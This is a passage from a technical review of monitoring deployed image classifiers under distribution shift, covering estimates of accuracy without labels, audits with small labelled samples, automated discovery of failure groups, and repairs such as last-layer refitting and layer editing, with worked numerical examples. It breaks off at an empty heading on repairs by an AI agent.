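High confidence on ruined images also made some changes hard to detect. When Sun and Lampert turned 80% of the pixels black or white at random, the most accurate of the five networks was about as confident as on clean images. Detecting this damage reliably took a batch of 1,000 images, but 30 were enough when only 60% of the pixels were damaged. The network labelled every image made entirely of random black and white pixels "window screen", and it was more confident on these images, on average, than on real photographs.

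Very large batches can trigger alarms for changes that may have no practical importance. With 10,000 images, a gap of 0.016 is enough. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. A system that tests a new batch every hour at $\alpha = 1\%$ will raise a false alarm about once every four days. The calculation assumes that the images in a batch are independent, which successive video frames are not.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

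The simplest estimate of accuracy is the average confidence score, but this works only if the scores are well calibrated on the new images. Garg and colleagues instead proposed using labelled reference images to choose a threshold, set so that the share of scores below it equals the model's error rate on those images. The estimated accuracy is then the share of new images that score above the threshold.

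In the invented example below, a model gets two of ten reference images wrong. The threshold must therefore have two scores below it, and 0.65 works. Those two scores need not belong to the images the model got wrong, because only the number of scores below the threshold matters.

| Images | Confidence scores | Above 0.65 | Estimated accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.99, 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.90, 0.84, 0.77, 0.70, 0.58, 0.45 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
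| Scanner with darker images | 0.97, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.62, 0.55, 0.51, 0.40 | 6 | 60% | 60% |
| Scanner that prints a marker | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.94, 0.91, 0.88, 0.83, 0.79, 0.60 | 9 | 90% | 50% |

The method works for the darker images because the model becomes less confident as it makes more errors. In the last row, the model mistakes the printed marker for a sign of disease, so it is confident and often wrong. The estimated accuracy rises by ten points while the actual accuracy falls by thirty. On a larger batch, KS(conf) might detect that the confidence scores are unusually high, but it could not distinguish this failure from a real improvement.

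Garg and colleagues tested the method on many kinds of changed image. These are some of the average errors in the estimated accuracy, in percentage points, after they had calibrated the scores on the original kind of image:

| Test images | Average confidence | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classes, images from other sources | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, varieties seen in training | 10.5 | 4.0 |
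| Living things, unseen varieties | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, varieties seen in training | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Objects, unseen varieties | 29.9 | 20.1 |

The threshold method was better in every row, but its errors were large for unseen varieties of known classes. One likely reason is that a classifier can be confident about a variety it has never seen, as with the bobcats.

A single threshold or calibration can also fit rare classes poorly, because the common classes largely determine it. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues therefore calibrate each class separately in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026). Their tool, MOVAL, also estimates performance for individual classes and for the pixels of an outlined region. These estimates can reveal a drop that overall accuracy hides, but they still depend on the model's confidence.

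### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When two classifiers give different labels to the same image, at least one of them is wrong. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of networks on more than 20 kinds of shift and found a way to use this. They compared how often each pair of networks agreed on familiar images and on new ones. For many shifts, the results for all pairs lay close to a straight line after rescaling:

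$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{familiar}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, spreads out percentages close to 0 and 100. When the pairs' agreement followed such a line, the networks' accuracies followed nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can find $a$ and $b$ from unlabelled images and use them to predict accuracy.

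Suppose that pairs of networks agreeing on 90% of familiar images agree on 80% of new ones, and pairs agreeing on 97% of familiar images agree on 92% of new ones. The line through these two points predicts that a network with 95% accuracy on familiar images will have about 88% accuracy on new ones.

On eight datasets where the pattern held, a refined version of this method had an average error of about two points or less on seven and 3.9 points on the eighth. On a set of cancer tissue images, where the pattern did not hold, its average error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for the threshold method. On wildlife photographs, where the pattern was also weak, its error was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for the threshold method and 4.5 for plain average confidence.

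Engineers using agreement can check without labels whether the pairs lie on a line, and distrust the estimate if they do not. The threshold method has no such check. But the agreement calculation needs at least three networks, although copies saved at different stages of training a single network also worked fairly well, with an average error of 2.2 points on one test and 3.6 on another.

Networks trained on the same images may also make the same mistakes. If all of them rely on the scanner's printed marker, they will agree on the same wrong answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes this problem and adds the predictions of a foundation model, a large model trained on very varied data, as a further check. This generally gave better estimates than earlier methods. It should help most when the foundation model does not make the same mistakes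 as the model under test.

### Estimating how many images have shifted

Torpmann-Hagen, Halvorsen and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Runtime Verification, Evaluation and Risk Assessment of Visual Deep Learning Systems*, estimate accuracy from the share of images that have shifted. If $p$ is that share, the overall accuracy is

$$A = (1-p)\,A_{\text{familiar}} + p\,A_{\text{shifted}}.$$

An OOD detector provides an estimate of $p$, but its errors need correcting. Let $r$ be the share of all images that it flags, $d$ the share of shifted images that it flags, and $f$ the share of familiar images that it flags by mistake. Then

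$$p = \frac{r-f}{d-f}.$$

One model labelled 91% of familiar wildlife images correctly but only 31% of shifted ones. Suppose a detector flags 90% of shifted images, 10% of familiar ones and 34% of the images the model receives in use. The estimated share of shifted images in use is then (0.34 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10), or 30%. Weighting the two accuracies by the share of each kind of image gives an estimated accuracy of 73%.

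Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues mixed familiar and shifted images from five datasets in known proportions. Their estimates of accuracy were typically off by 1 to 10 percentage points. Assuming that accuracy had not changed was usually as good as these estimates when shifted images were rare, but often at least ten times further off than them when shifted images were common.

The method's main weakness is that it uses one accuracy for all shifted images. A model that outlines polyps, small growths in the bowel, succeeded on 87% of familiar images and on 74%, 71% and 33% of the images in three other collections. Suppose engineers used 74% as the accuracy for shifted images, but half the images in use resembled the 33% collection and the rest were familiar. They would estimate an accuracy of about 80% when the true figure was 60%.

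Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues also used the polyp model to show how detection affects costs. In their illustrative figures, a correct result costs \$635 per patient, a missed polyp \$6,735, and having a clinician examine every case about \$1,925. Once about 40% of the images had shifted, using the model alone cost more than having a clinician examine every case. If a clinician examined only the flagged images, the system remained cheaper until about 90% had shifted. The estimated cost of using the model alone was much too low when most images had shifted, which is when an operator would most need a warning.

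### Harmless and harmful shifts

Detecting a real change in the images does not show that the model has become less accurate. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with two chest X-ray classifiers in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*. They altered the classifiers' internal activity in ways that did not affect the last layer's output, apart from tiny rounding differences. A test on the internal activity raised an alarm in all six cases, while a test on the raw output scores raised none.

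They then changed the X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and different brightness. The test on internal activity raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the test on the outputs in 52%. To see which signals reflected real harm, they measured harm as the rise in the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of a finding and the truth (1 if present, 0 if absent). They used the signals to predict this rise for a kind of change left out when fitting the prediction. Predictions based on the shift in the model's average predicted probabilities had an average error of 0.007, about half the 0.015 from assuming the same rise every time. Predictions based on the signals from internal activity did no better than that assumption.

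The result was different for the AUROC, which here measures how well a model ranks patients with a finding above patients without it. One of the internal-activity signals best predicted a drop in AUROC, and the average probability did worse than assuming the same drop every time. A hospital therefore has to decide which kind of deterioration matters before choosing a signal. Both classifiers fell short of the minimum standard that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, but two better networks showed the same contrast between changes in internal activity and changes in output.

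Hospital images can also change detectably while a classifier's performance stays nearly the same. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) replayed 239,235 chest X-rays that an Ontario hospital group took between 2016 and 2020. They compared samples of 500 images from different periods, using image features and the outputs of a classifier for 14 findings. The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the classifier's average AUROC barely changed.

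The AUROC stayed stable, so this alarm was not proof that the classifier had lost accuracy. However, the classifier may still have been inadequate, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings and the AUROC therefore did not measure how well the classifier served patients with the new disease. Averaging can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues simulated a larger share of patients from one hospital site, the average measures changed by less than 3%, while some individual findings changed more.

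The same tests missed other changes, depending on the sample size and which group of patients increased. With samples of 4,000 images, the tests raised an alarm after a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but only after a 30% increase in patients over 65 or a 40% increase in male patients. With samples of 500, they raised no alarm for any increase in male patients up to 50%. Kore and colleagues note that a small hospital may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

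Sometimes an alarm coincides with a real drop in performance. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a model that checks the position of feeding tubes on X-rays. When the images came from another manufacturer's equipment, a test on the model's outputs raised an alarm and the model's AUROC fell.

Some newer methods aim to raise an alarm only for harmful shifts. Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement between models for this purpose and prove that their monitor, D3M, detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions. As in the example of the two hospitals, the images alone cannot show whether such assumptions hold. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods for estimating performance commonly assume covariate shift, in which only the mix of images changes. This assumption would fail if doctors began to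 use a stricter definition of a disease.

Results also depend on how a test defines a harmful shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which studies tabular data rather than images, calls a shift harmful only if the drop in accuracy is too large to be explained by chance. With 1,280 labelled examples, the limit is 4.8 percentage points, so a fall from 95% to 91% would count as benign, although it nearly doubles the number of errors. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead calls a shift harmful if the average loss rises too far above its level under normal conditions. This definition is more useful in practice because the acceptable increase can depend on the consequences of an error.

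Engineers can test the effect of a change before it happens, but only if they anticipate the change. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) uses generated images to simulate changes such as taking X-rays with a different scanner. Performance on these images correctly predicted whether performance on real images would rise or fall in every scanner comparison and in 83% of comparisons between patient groups.

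### Labelling a small random sample

Estimating accuracy without labels "remains an open problem", according to *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026). The alternative is to have people label a random sample of recent images. If the true accuracy is $a$, the accuracy measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

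At 95% accuracy, this is 2.2 percentage points with 100 labels and 1.1 with 400. Suppose engineers know that a model was 95% accurate when it entered use, and they choose an alarm rule that gives a false alarm in about 3% of audits. The chance of an alarm is then:

| Labels | Alarm rule | Accuracy still 95% | Accuracy now 92% | Accuracy now 88% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 or more errors | 3% | 28% | 77% |
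| 400 | 29 or more errors | 3% | 74% | over 99% |

An audit with 100 labels will probably detect a seven-point drop in accuracy but will probably miss a three-point drop. With 400 labels, it will detect a three-point drop about three times in four. Detecting a one-point drop that often would take about 3,200 labels.

The same formula can be used to calculate how many randomly chosen images would have to be labelled to match the accuracy of a method without labels. In the hardest case, a model with 50% accuracy, about 220 labelled images would match the threshold method's average error of 2.7 points on satellite images. For unseen varieties of objects, where the average error was 20.1 points, four would be enough. The threshold method can therefore save a lot of labelling under some shifts, but there is no reliable way to tell whether a given shift is one of them without labels.

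The labelled sample has to be random and recent. If engineers label only the images that a monitor has rejected, they will overestimate the error rate and miss the model's confident errors. Kore and colleagues warn that an audit can also go wrong if it keeps using an old mix of patients. Suppose a model is right for 95% of men and 80% of women. An audit of 90 men and 10 women would show about 93.5% accuracy. If women later made up 90% of patients, the true accuracy would fall to 81.5%, but an audit with the old mix would still show 93.5%.

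A model's accuracy is harder to audit for rare diseases. If 1% of patients have a disease, a random sample of 400 patients will include about four who have it, too few to show how often the model misses it. Engineers would need to find and label more patients with the disease, including some whom the model had called healthy.

Kore and colleagues suggest using an alarm from a batch test to decide when to pay for new labels. This reduces labelling when labels are expensive, but it leaves the model unchecked if a harmful change does not trigger the test. A hospital could also label a small sample at regular intervals to check for such changes.

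An audit that confirms a drop gives the hospital grounds to send more images to a radiologist or withdraw the model. It provides much less information about the cause, because at 92% accuracy a sample of 400 images contains about 32 errors, which may be too few to show what the affected images have in common.

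## Experiments on finding the kinds of image a model gets wrong

An audit can give a reassuring accuracy figure for a model that often fails on one kind of image. These are invented results for a model that detects stop signs:

| Conditions | Images | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 7,000 | 140 | 98% |
| Night | 1,500 | 75 | 95% |
| Rain | 1,000 | 85 | 91.5% |
| Snow | 500 | 200 | 60% |
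| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

Snowy images are 5% of the total but account for 40% of the errors.

Knowing about such a failure group helps even before anyone repairs the model. A system that rejected every snowy image would have a safety gain of 0.02 and an availability cost of 0.03, and the error rate on the remaining images would be 3.2%. But the table requires a weather label for every image, which most image collections lack, and engineers may not suspect that weather matters.

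### How Domino searches for failure groups

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe an automatic search that needs only labelled test images and the model's predictions. One of their examples is a model that detects collapsed lungs in X-rays. Such models can learn to rely on chest drains, the tubes that doctors use to treat the condition, and then miss collapsed lungs in patients who have no drain. Domino looks for groups like this in three steps:

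1. **Embed.** CLIP or a similar model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding.
2. **Cluster.** Domino sorts the images into groups that have similar embeddings, the same true labels and the same predictions.
3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a group and subtracts the average for the group's most common class. From thousands of candidate phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding best matches the remainder. Without the subtraction, the best match might simply be the name of the class.

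In the clustering step, the probability that an image belongs to group $j$ is proportional to

$$\pi_j\,p_j(z)\,\big[p_j(y)\,p_j(\hat{y})\big]^{\gamma}.$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the group's share of all images, and $p_j(z)$ measures how well the image's embedding $z$ fits the group. The other two terms are the shares of the group with the same true label $y$ and the same prediction $\hat{y}$ as the image. The setting $\gamma$ controls how much the labels and predictions count compared with appearance.

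Suppose the model calls an X-ray of a collapsed lung healthy, and the X-ray looks equally typical of two groups of the same size. Both groups contain only X-rays of collapsed lungs, but the model called 80% of one group healthy and 10% of the other. With $\gamma = 0$, the X-ray is equally likely to belong to either group. With $\gamma = 1$, it is eight times as likely to belong to the group with more errors as to the other.

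Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known failure groups, using photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings. To create these groups, they made some kinds of image rare in training, linked a class to a misleading cue or added wrong labels. In some settings they simulated the model's errors instead. Domino found 36% of the groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the group's name or a synonym in 35 to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group. But when the cause was a misleading cue, simply sorting the photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's clustering.

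Domino missed nearly two thirds of the groups, so finding no failure groups is weak evidence that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues themselves warn that such tools could give engineers a false sense of security.

### What people conclude from the groups

Engineers also have to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students who had machine learning experience. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the researchers had not planted its errors.

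The students saw groups of 20 photographs, each group showing one type of object, such as skis or broccoli. Of the 60 groups, 20 came from Domino and 20 from PlaneSpot, a clustering method from Plumb, Johnson and colleagues' *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022). The remaining 20 were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, three students independently described the kind of image they thought the model did badly on, such as broccoli on pizza.

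Johnson and colleagues then looked for up to 40 photographs that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 images that fit the description |
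|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant for correct descriptions. Both algorithms differed significantly from random errors in the number of images that fit the description. The photographs used for checking came from the same collection as the groups, so some of the errors that suggested a description may also have been counted as evidence for it.

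Coherent groups were no more likely to lead to correct descriptions. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all groups from the two algorithms. The three students gave the same description for only 25% of these groups, and three different ones for 30%.

### Why a coherent group can be a false lead

The algorithms select images that look alike and that the model gets wrong, so they can leave out similar images that it gets right. Suppose a collection contains 200 photographs of stop signs in snow, and the model misses the sign in 10 of them, giving it an accuracy of 95%. An algorithm returns those 10 along with 10 of the other 190. All 20 show snow and half are errors, so someone who saw only these images could wrongly conclude that the model generally fails in snow. The cause might be narrower, such as snow covering part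 of the sign. A system that rejected all 200 photographs would discard 190 correct outputs to catch 10 errors.

A model can also appear to do badly on a small group by chance, as *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) warns in a study of tabular data. If a model makes random errors on 5% of images, a group of 10 images has about a 1.2% chance of containing three or more errors. In a search through 3,000 such groups, about 35 would appear to have an accuracy of 70% or less.

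*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for text data that tries to find every example matching a description, not only those the model gets wrong. The same idea applies to images, and a sample of the matching images is enough to test for a large difference in error rate. For example, engineers could check 40 new images from a suspected failure group and accept the group if the model got six or more wrong. A group with an ordinary error rate of 5% would meet this threshold only about 1% of the time, while one with a 40% error rate would almost always meet it.

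### Searching for failures with a person in charge

Domino can find only failures that occur in the available test images. Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, developed AdaVision, a tool that searches a much larger collection under a user's direction:

1. The user enters a topic, such as "stop sign", and the tool uses CLIP to find matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion captioned images.
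2. The model under test processes the pictures, and the user marks some of the results as right, wrong or off topic.
3. The next search combines the topic with up to three of the marked pictures, preferably failures, to find similar ones. Small classifiers trained on the user's marks put likely failures at the top.
4. The language model GPT-3 suggests further topics, based partly on those that have already produced many failures.

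Gao and colleagues tested the tool AdaVision with 40 participants who had studied machine learning. Each participant did one round with AdaVision and one with an ordinary text search, for 15 to 20 minutes each. They tested an image classifier, a commercial object detector from Google or a model that writes captions. They found nearly twice as many failures with AdaVision. Twelve participants found at least two failure groups with AdaVision, while only one did with the ordinary search. The failures included Google's detector missing stop signs partly covered by snow.

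In a separate comparison with Domino, Gao and colleagues collected 50 fresh images for each usable description and measured how often two classifiers failed on them:

| Images | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Any photograph of the object | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Groups from Domino, with two ways of writing descriptions | 7.3% and 8.6% | 25.5% and 20.4% |
| Groups from AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

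The AdaVision groups came from tests of ViT-H/14 but also revealed weaknesses in ResNet-50. The Domino figures exclude descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the object, such as "a photo of setup by banana". The excluded descriptions made up 62% of those written with one method and 33% of those written with the other.

Domino's groups still had about six times the failure rate of ordinary photographs on ViT-H/14. Domino also had few errors to work from, because its test collection contained only 50 images per class, of which the classifier got about six wrong. In the experiment by Johnson and colleagues, the model was weaker and people wrote the descriptions, which may explain why Domino was more useful there.

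AdaVision needs a large collection of suitable images, and Gao and colleagues caution that LAION-5B may not be appropriate for medical or satellite imagery. A high failure rate on a group of images also does not mean that the group causes many errors in use. If a model fails on 28.5% of a group's images but the group makes up only one in 10,000 images, the group accounts for about three errors per 100,000 images.

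### Whether explanations reveal an unsuspected cue

Searching for errors does not reveal that a model relies on an irrelevant cue if that cue still gives the right answers on the test images. This happened with the older archive of chest X-rays, where the COVID-19 classifier was always right. Engineers therefore also use explanations of individual predictions.

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested several kinds of explanation. A saliency map highlights the pixels the output is most sensitive to. SmoothGrad, the version used in the paper's user study, averages this sensitivity over many noisy copies of the image. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept, such as floppy ears, that the user defines with example images. Influence ranking lists the training images that most affected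 a prediction.

The researchers added a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to images from other classes made it predict the class linked to the cue more than 85% of the time.

In the user study, 200 participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some participants knew about the possible cues and others did not. A control condition showed only the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

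| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who were warned and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, saliency maps and TCAV lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, which showed some doubt but not rejection. Participants who used influence rankings gave sound and faulty models the same rating.

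Saliency maps can also highlight a cue that the model ignores. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag. Identical maps would score 1. For dog photographs with a tag, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it did not, so a highlighted tag was almost no evidence that the model used it. For the blurred background, the score was only 0.30 even when the model relied on the blur.

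TCAV gave fewer false alarms, but it tests only the concepts a user supplies. Someone who checks whether a bone X-ray model uses the wrist and finger joints will not discover that it relies on a hospital tag.

### Language models that propose what to test

Newer methods use language models to suggest possible failures. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses GPT to list attributes that might cause errors, such as lighting or background, and to label every image with them. It then searches for combinations of attributes with high error rates, ignoring groups with fewer than 10 images. It found about 500 failure groups for CLIP. It also predicts failure groups that the test images do not contain, and on some of these the classifiers' performance fell by as much as 64.6%.

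In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni (2025) instead searches along dimensions that safety experts choose in advance, and corrects for mistakes in the automatic labels. This approach may miss unexpected failures, but its results are easier to turn into limits on the operational design domain.

Simple attributes can miss relationships between objects, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to write whole descriptions of possible failures. A vision-language model then estimates the probability that each image region fits a description, and the method keeps the description only if errors become more common as this probability rises. In tests on object detectors, "dumpsters that look like trucks" passed this check, but "very distant cars"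 did not.

To test GH-ESD on natural errors, Zhang and colleagues had three experts define 21 failure groups for object detectors. Other people spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these groups and to a similar set for segmentation. Of the ten images GH-ESD ranked highest for each expert group, an average of 73% belonged to the group, compared with 63% for HiBug2. Of the 102 groups GH-ESD proposed, 74% were related to an expert group, compared with 36% of the 3,666 that HiBug2 proposed.

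Zhang and colleagues replaced all errors outside the expert groups with correct answers, which made the test easier than real use. The language model that proposed the descriptions also judged whether they were related to the expert groups. Descriptions from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% on their own, while those from the images scored 21%. Much of the success therefore came from general knowledge of what usually makes images difficult.

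Tests with planted faults can be too easy. Waterbirds is a set of photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Both Domino and GH-ESD scored 100% at finding its known failure groups, although Domino did much worse on natural errors. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which studies explanations of models' internal components, warns that systems built on language models may reproduce published findings from memory or by informed guessing. Such systems could do the same when tested on well-known image collections.

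### Agents that run their own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that forms and tests hypotheses about which visual attributes a model relies on. For a model that recognises vases, for example, SAIA might hypothesise that the model relies on flowers. It tests this by generating or editing images, then checks its conclusion on new images of vases with and without flowers. If the model's scores for the two groups do not differ enough, SAIA revises the hypothesis and tries again, usually for two to four rounds.

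The main test used 130 models with planted cues. It measured how often SAIA's description correctly predicted whether a model would give an image a high or low score, using 20 newly generated images. SAIA did better than three methods that did not revise their conclusions. In another test, it identified both cues in four of five models that required two cues together, but in only one of five models for which either cue was enough. Li and colleagues think it probably stopped after finding one cue.

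In models without planted faults, SAIA found that CLIP relied on classroom backgrounds to recognise teachers and that the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. The detector's scores were lower on new images without crosswalks, but these images were artificial, and a lower score does not always mean a missed pedestrian. Measuring the danger would require labelled photographs of people crossing roads where there is no crosswalk.

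*Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) trains an agent to ask a vision-language model questions about images, choosing questions the model is likely to answer wrongly. The agent found 126 failures, while the best alternative method found 109. Another vision-language model labels the answers as right or wrong, so its mistakes affect both counts.

A description that correctly predicts a model's errors may not explain them. *CB-SLICE* (2026) criticises methods that use an outside model to describe failure groups, because the description may not reflect how the tested model reaches its predictions. It instead searches for failure groups in models that base their predictions on named concepts. This ties the description more closely to the model's decisions, but only works for models of that kind.

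## Experiments on correcting a faulty model

Once engineers know that a model misses stop signs in snow, they can try to repair it. Full retraining can change every weight in the network. Repairs that need less compute change only the last layer, one earlier layer, or less than 1% of the weights, so they depend more on what the rest of the network has already learned.

### Adding images and retraining

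The most familiar repair is to label images the model got wrong, add them to the training set and retrain the model. If a misleading cue does not predict the label in the new images, relying on that cue reduces training errors less than before.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested how the mix of training images affects accuracy. They made several versions of Waterbirds, the set of photographs in which most birds appear against their usual background, and trained a network on each. The middle column below gives the accuracy for the worst group, the combination of bird and background with the highest error rate. For the last column, they replaced the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey.

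| Training images with the usual background | Worst group | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |

Balancing the backgrounds removed most of the problem. But these networks were trained on image sets made for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how much a few extra photographs would help. Real photographs of waterbirds on land are also hard to find.

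Retraining can make a model worse on ordinary images. Kirichenko and colleagues report that a network trained on ImageNet and on copies of its images without their natural textures was 45.7% accurate on corrupted photographs, compared with 39.8% for a network trained on ImageNet alone. On ordinary photographs, however, its accuracy was 74.6% instead of 76.0%, or about 700 more errors on the 50,000 test images.

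Training briefly (fine-tuning) on only a few new images is riskier. In *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues fine-tuned classifiers on altered images of a single class, such as cars with wooden wheels. This fixed many errors in that class, but in other classes with the same alteration, such as scooters with wooden wheels, it typically caused more errors than it fixed. This is probably because a network shown wooden wheels only on cars can learn to treat them as a sign of a car. New training images should therefore show the difficult feature in several classes.

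### Refitting the last layer

A classifier's last layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to get a raw score for each class. Refitting discards these weights and learns new ones from a balanced set of images, while the rest of the network stays the same.

Suppose a network has just two features. The bird feature is +1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and −1 if it looks like a landbird, and it is right on 90% of images whatever the background. The background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and it matches the bird in 95% of training images. The best weight for a feature that is right with probability $q$ is then $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, which gives

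$$\text{score} = 2.2\times\text{bird} + 2.9\times\text{background}.$$

A positive score means "waterbird". A waterbird on land scores 2.2 − 2.9 = −0.7, so the network classifies it as a landbird. The background always determines the classification because it has the larger weight.

In a balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its weight is $\ln 1 = 0$. The refitted layer uses the bird alone:

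| Images | Original last layer | Refitted last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 100% | 90% |
| Unusual background | 0% | 90% |
| 95% with the usual background | 95% | 90% |
| 50% with the usual background | 50% | 90% |

Refitting helps here only if fewer than 90% of the images the model is used on have the usual background. Otherwise the background is the better predictor, and ignoring it causes more errors overall.

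The real Waterbirds results follow the same pattern. When Kirichenko and colleagues refitted a network's last layer, accuracy on the worst group rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, calculated for the original mix of backgrounds, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Refitting worked because the network had already learned to recognise the birds, as the tests with grey backgrounds showed.

Refitting takes only minutes on one graphics processor, even for 1.2 million images, but it cannot add features that the network lacks. In a test with images whose shape matched one class and texture another, an ordinary ImageNet network chose the class that matched the shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting on images without natural textures raised this to 34.0%, while training a whole network on such images raised it to 81.4%.

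The balanced set also takes work to build, because someone has to know the misleading cue and label it. Some earlier studies suggested that refitting could help even when the new images were as unbalanced as the training set. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found no improvement when the balance was actually the same. The earlier gains came mainly from better balance, either in the images or in how much weight each one was given.

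One method they examined achieves this balance without labels for the cue. It weights each image in proportion to $e^{-\gamma p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the right label, and also adjusts for class size. Images on which the original model did poorly therefore count more, and these roughly indicate the neglected groups. With $\gamma = 4$, an image with $p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one with $p = 0.9$.

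Refitting the last layer may not entirely remove a model's reliance on a misleading cue. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy for the worst group but leaves the model susceptible to such cues.

### Editing one learned rule

Santurkar and colleagues change one layer so that the network treats one thing as if it were another, such as a snowy road as an ordinary road. Let $k^*$ be the layer's input for the snowy road and $v^*$ its output for the ordinary road. For a simple layer that multiplies its input by a matrix $W$, the edit is

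$$W' = W + (v^*-Wk^*)\,a^{\top}, \quad\text{with } a^{\top}k^*=1.$$

The edited layer then gives $W'k^* = v^*$. For any other input $k$, the output changes by $(v^*-Wk^*)$ times $a^{\top}k$. If $a^{\top}k$ is zero for grass, the edit doesn't affect grass. If it is 0.6 for a ski slope, the output for the slope changes 60% as much as that for the snowy road. The method therefore sets $a$ to keep $a^{\top}k$ small for typical inputs.

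Santurkar and colleagues made the edit using one picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with snow. The edited classifier made fewer errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow, while fine-tuning on the same picture did not help. Of 246 ordinary test images containing snow, the classifier got 227 right before the edit and 224 after it.

A second edit dealt with misleading text. CLIP, the model that matches images with text, labelled household objects "iPod" when someone attached paper with that word on it. Santurkar and colleagues edited CLIP to treat the word as blank paper, which fixed all of these errors in their test. Such edits require someone to identify the cue and judge that it is irrelevant. For example, treating snow as road would be a mistake for classes the model can recognise only by the snow.

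*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is designed to protect existing diagnoses when editing medical classifiers. It restricts changes $\Delta$ to a null space, so that $\Delta k = 0$ and the layer's output stays exactly the same for the protected inputs. This guarantee is useful if the protected inputs represent later patients well, but it cannot rule out new errors on unusual cases.

### Repairs by an AI agent

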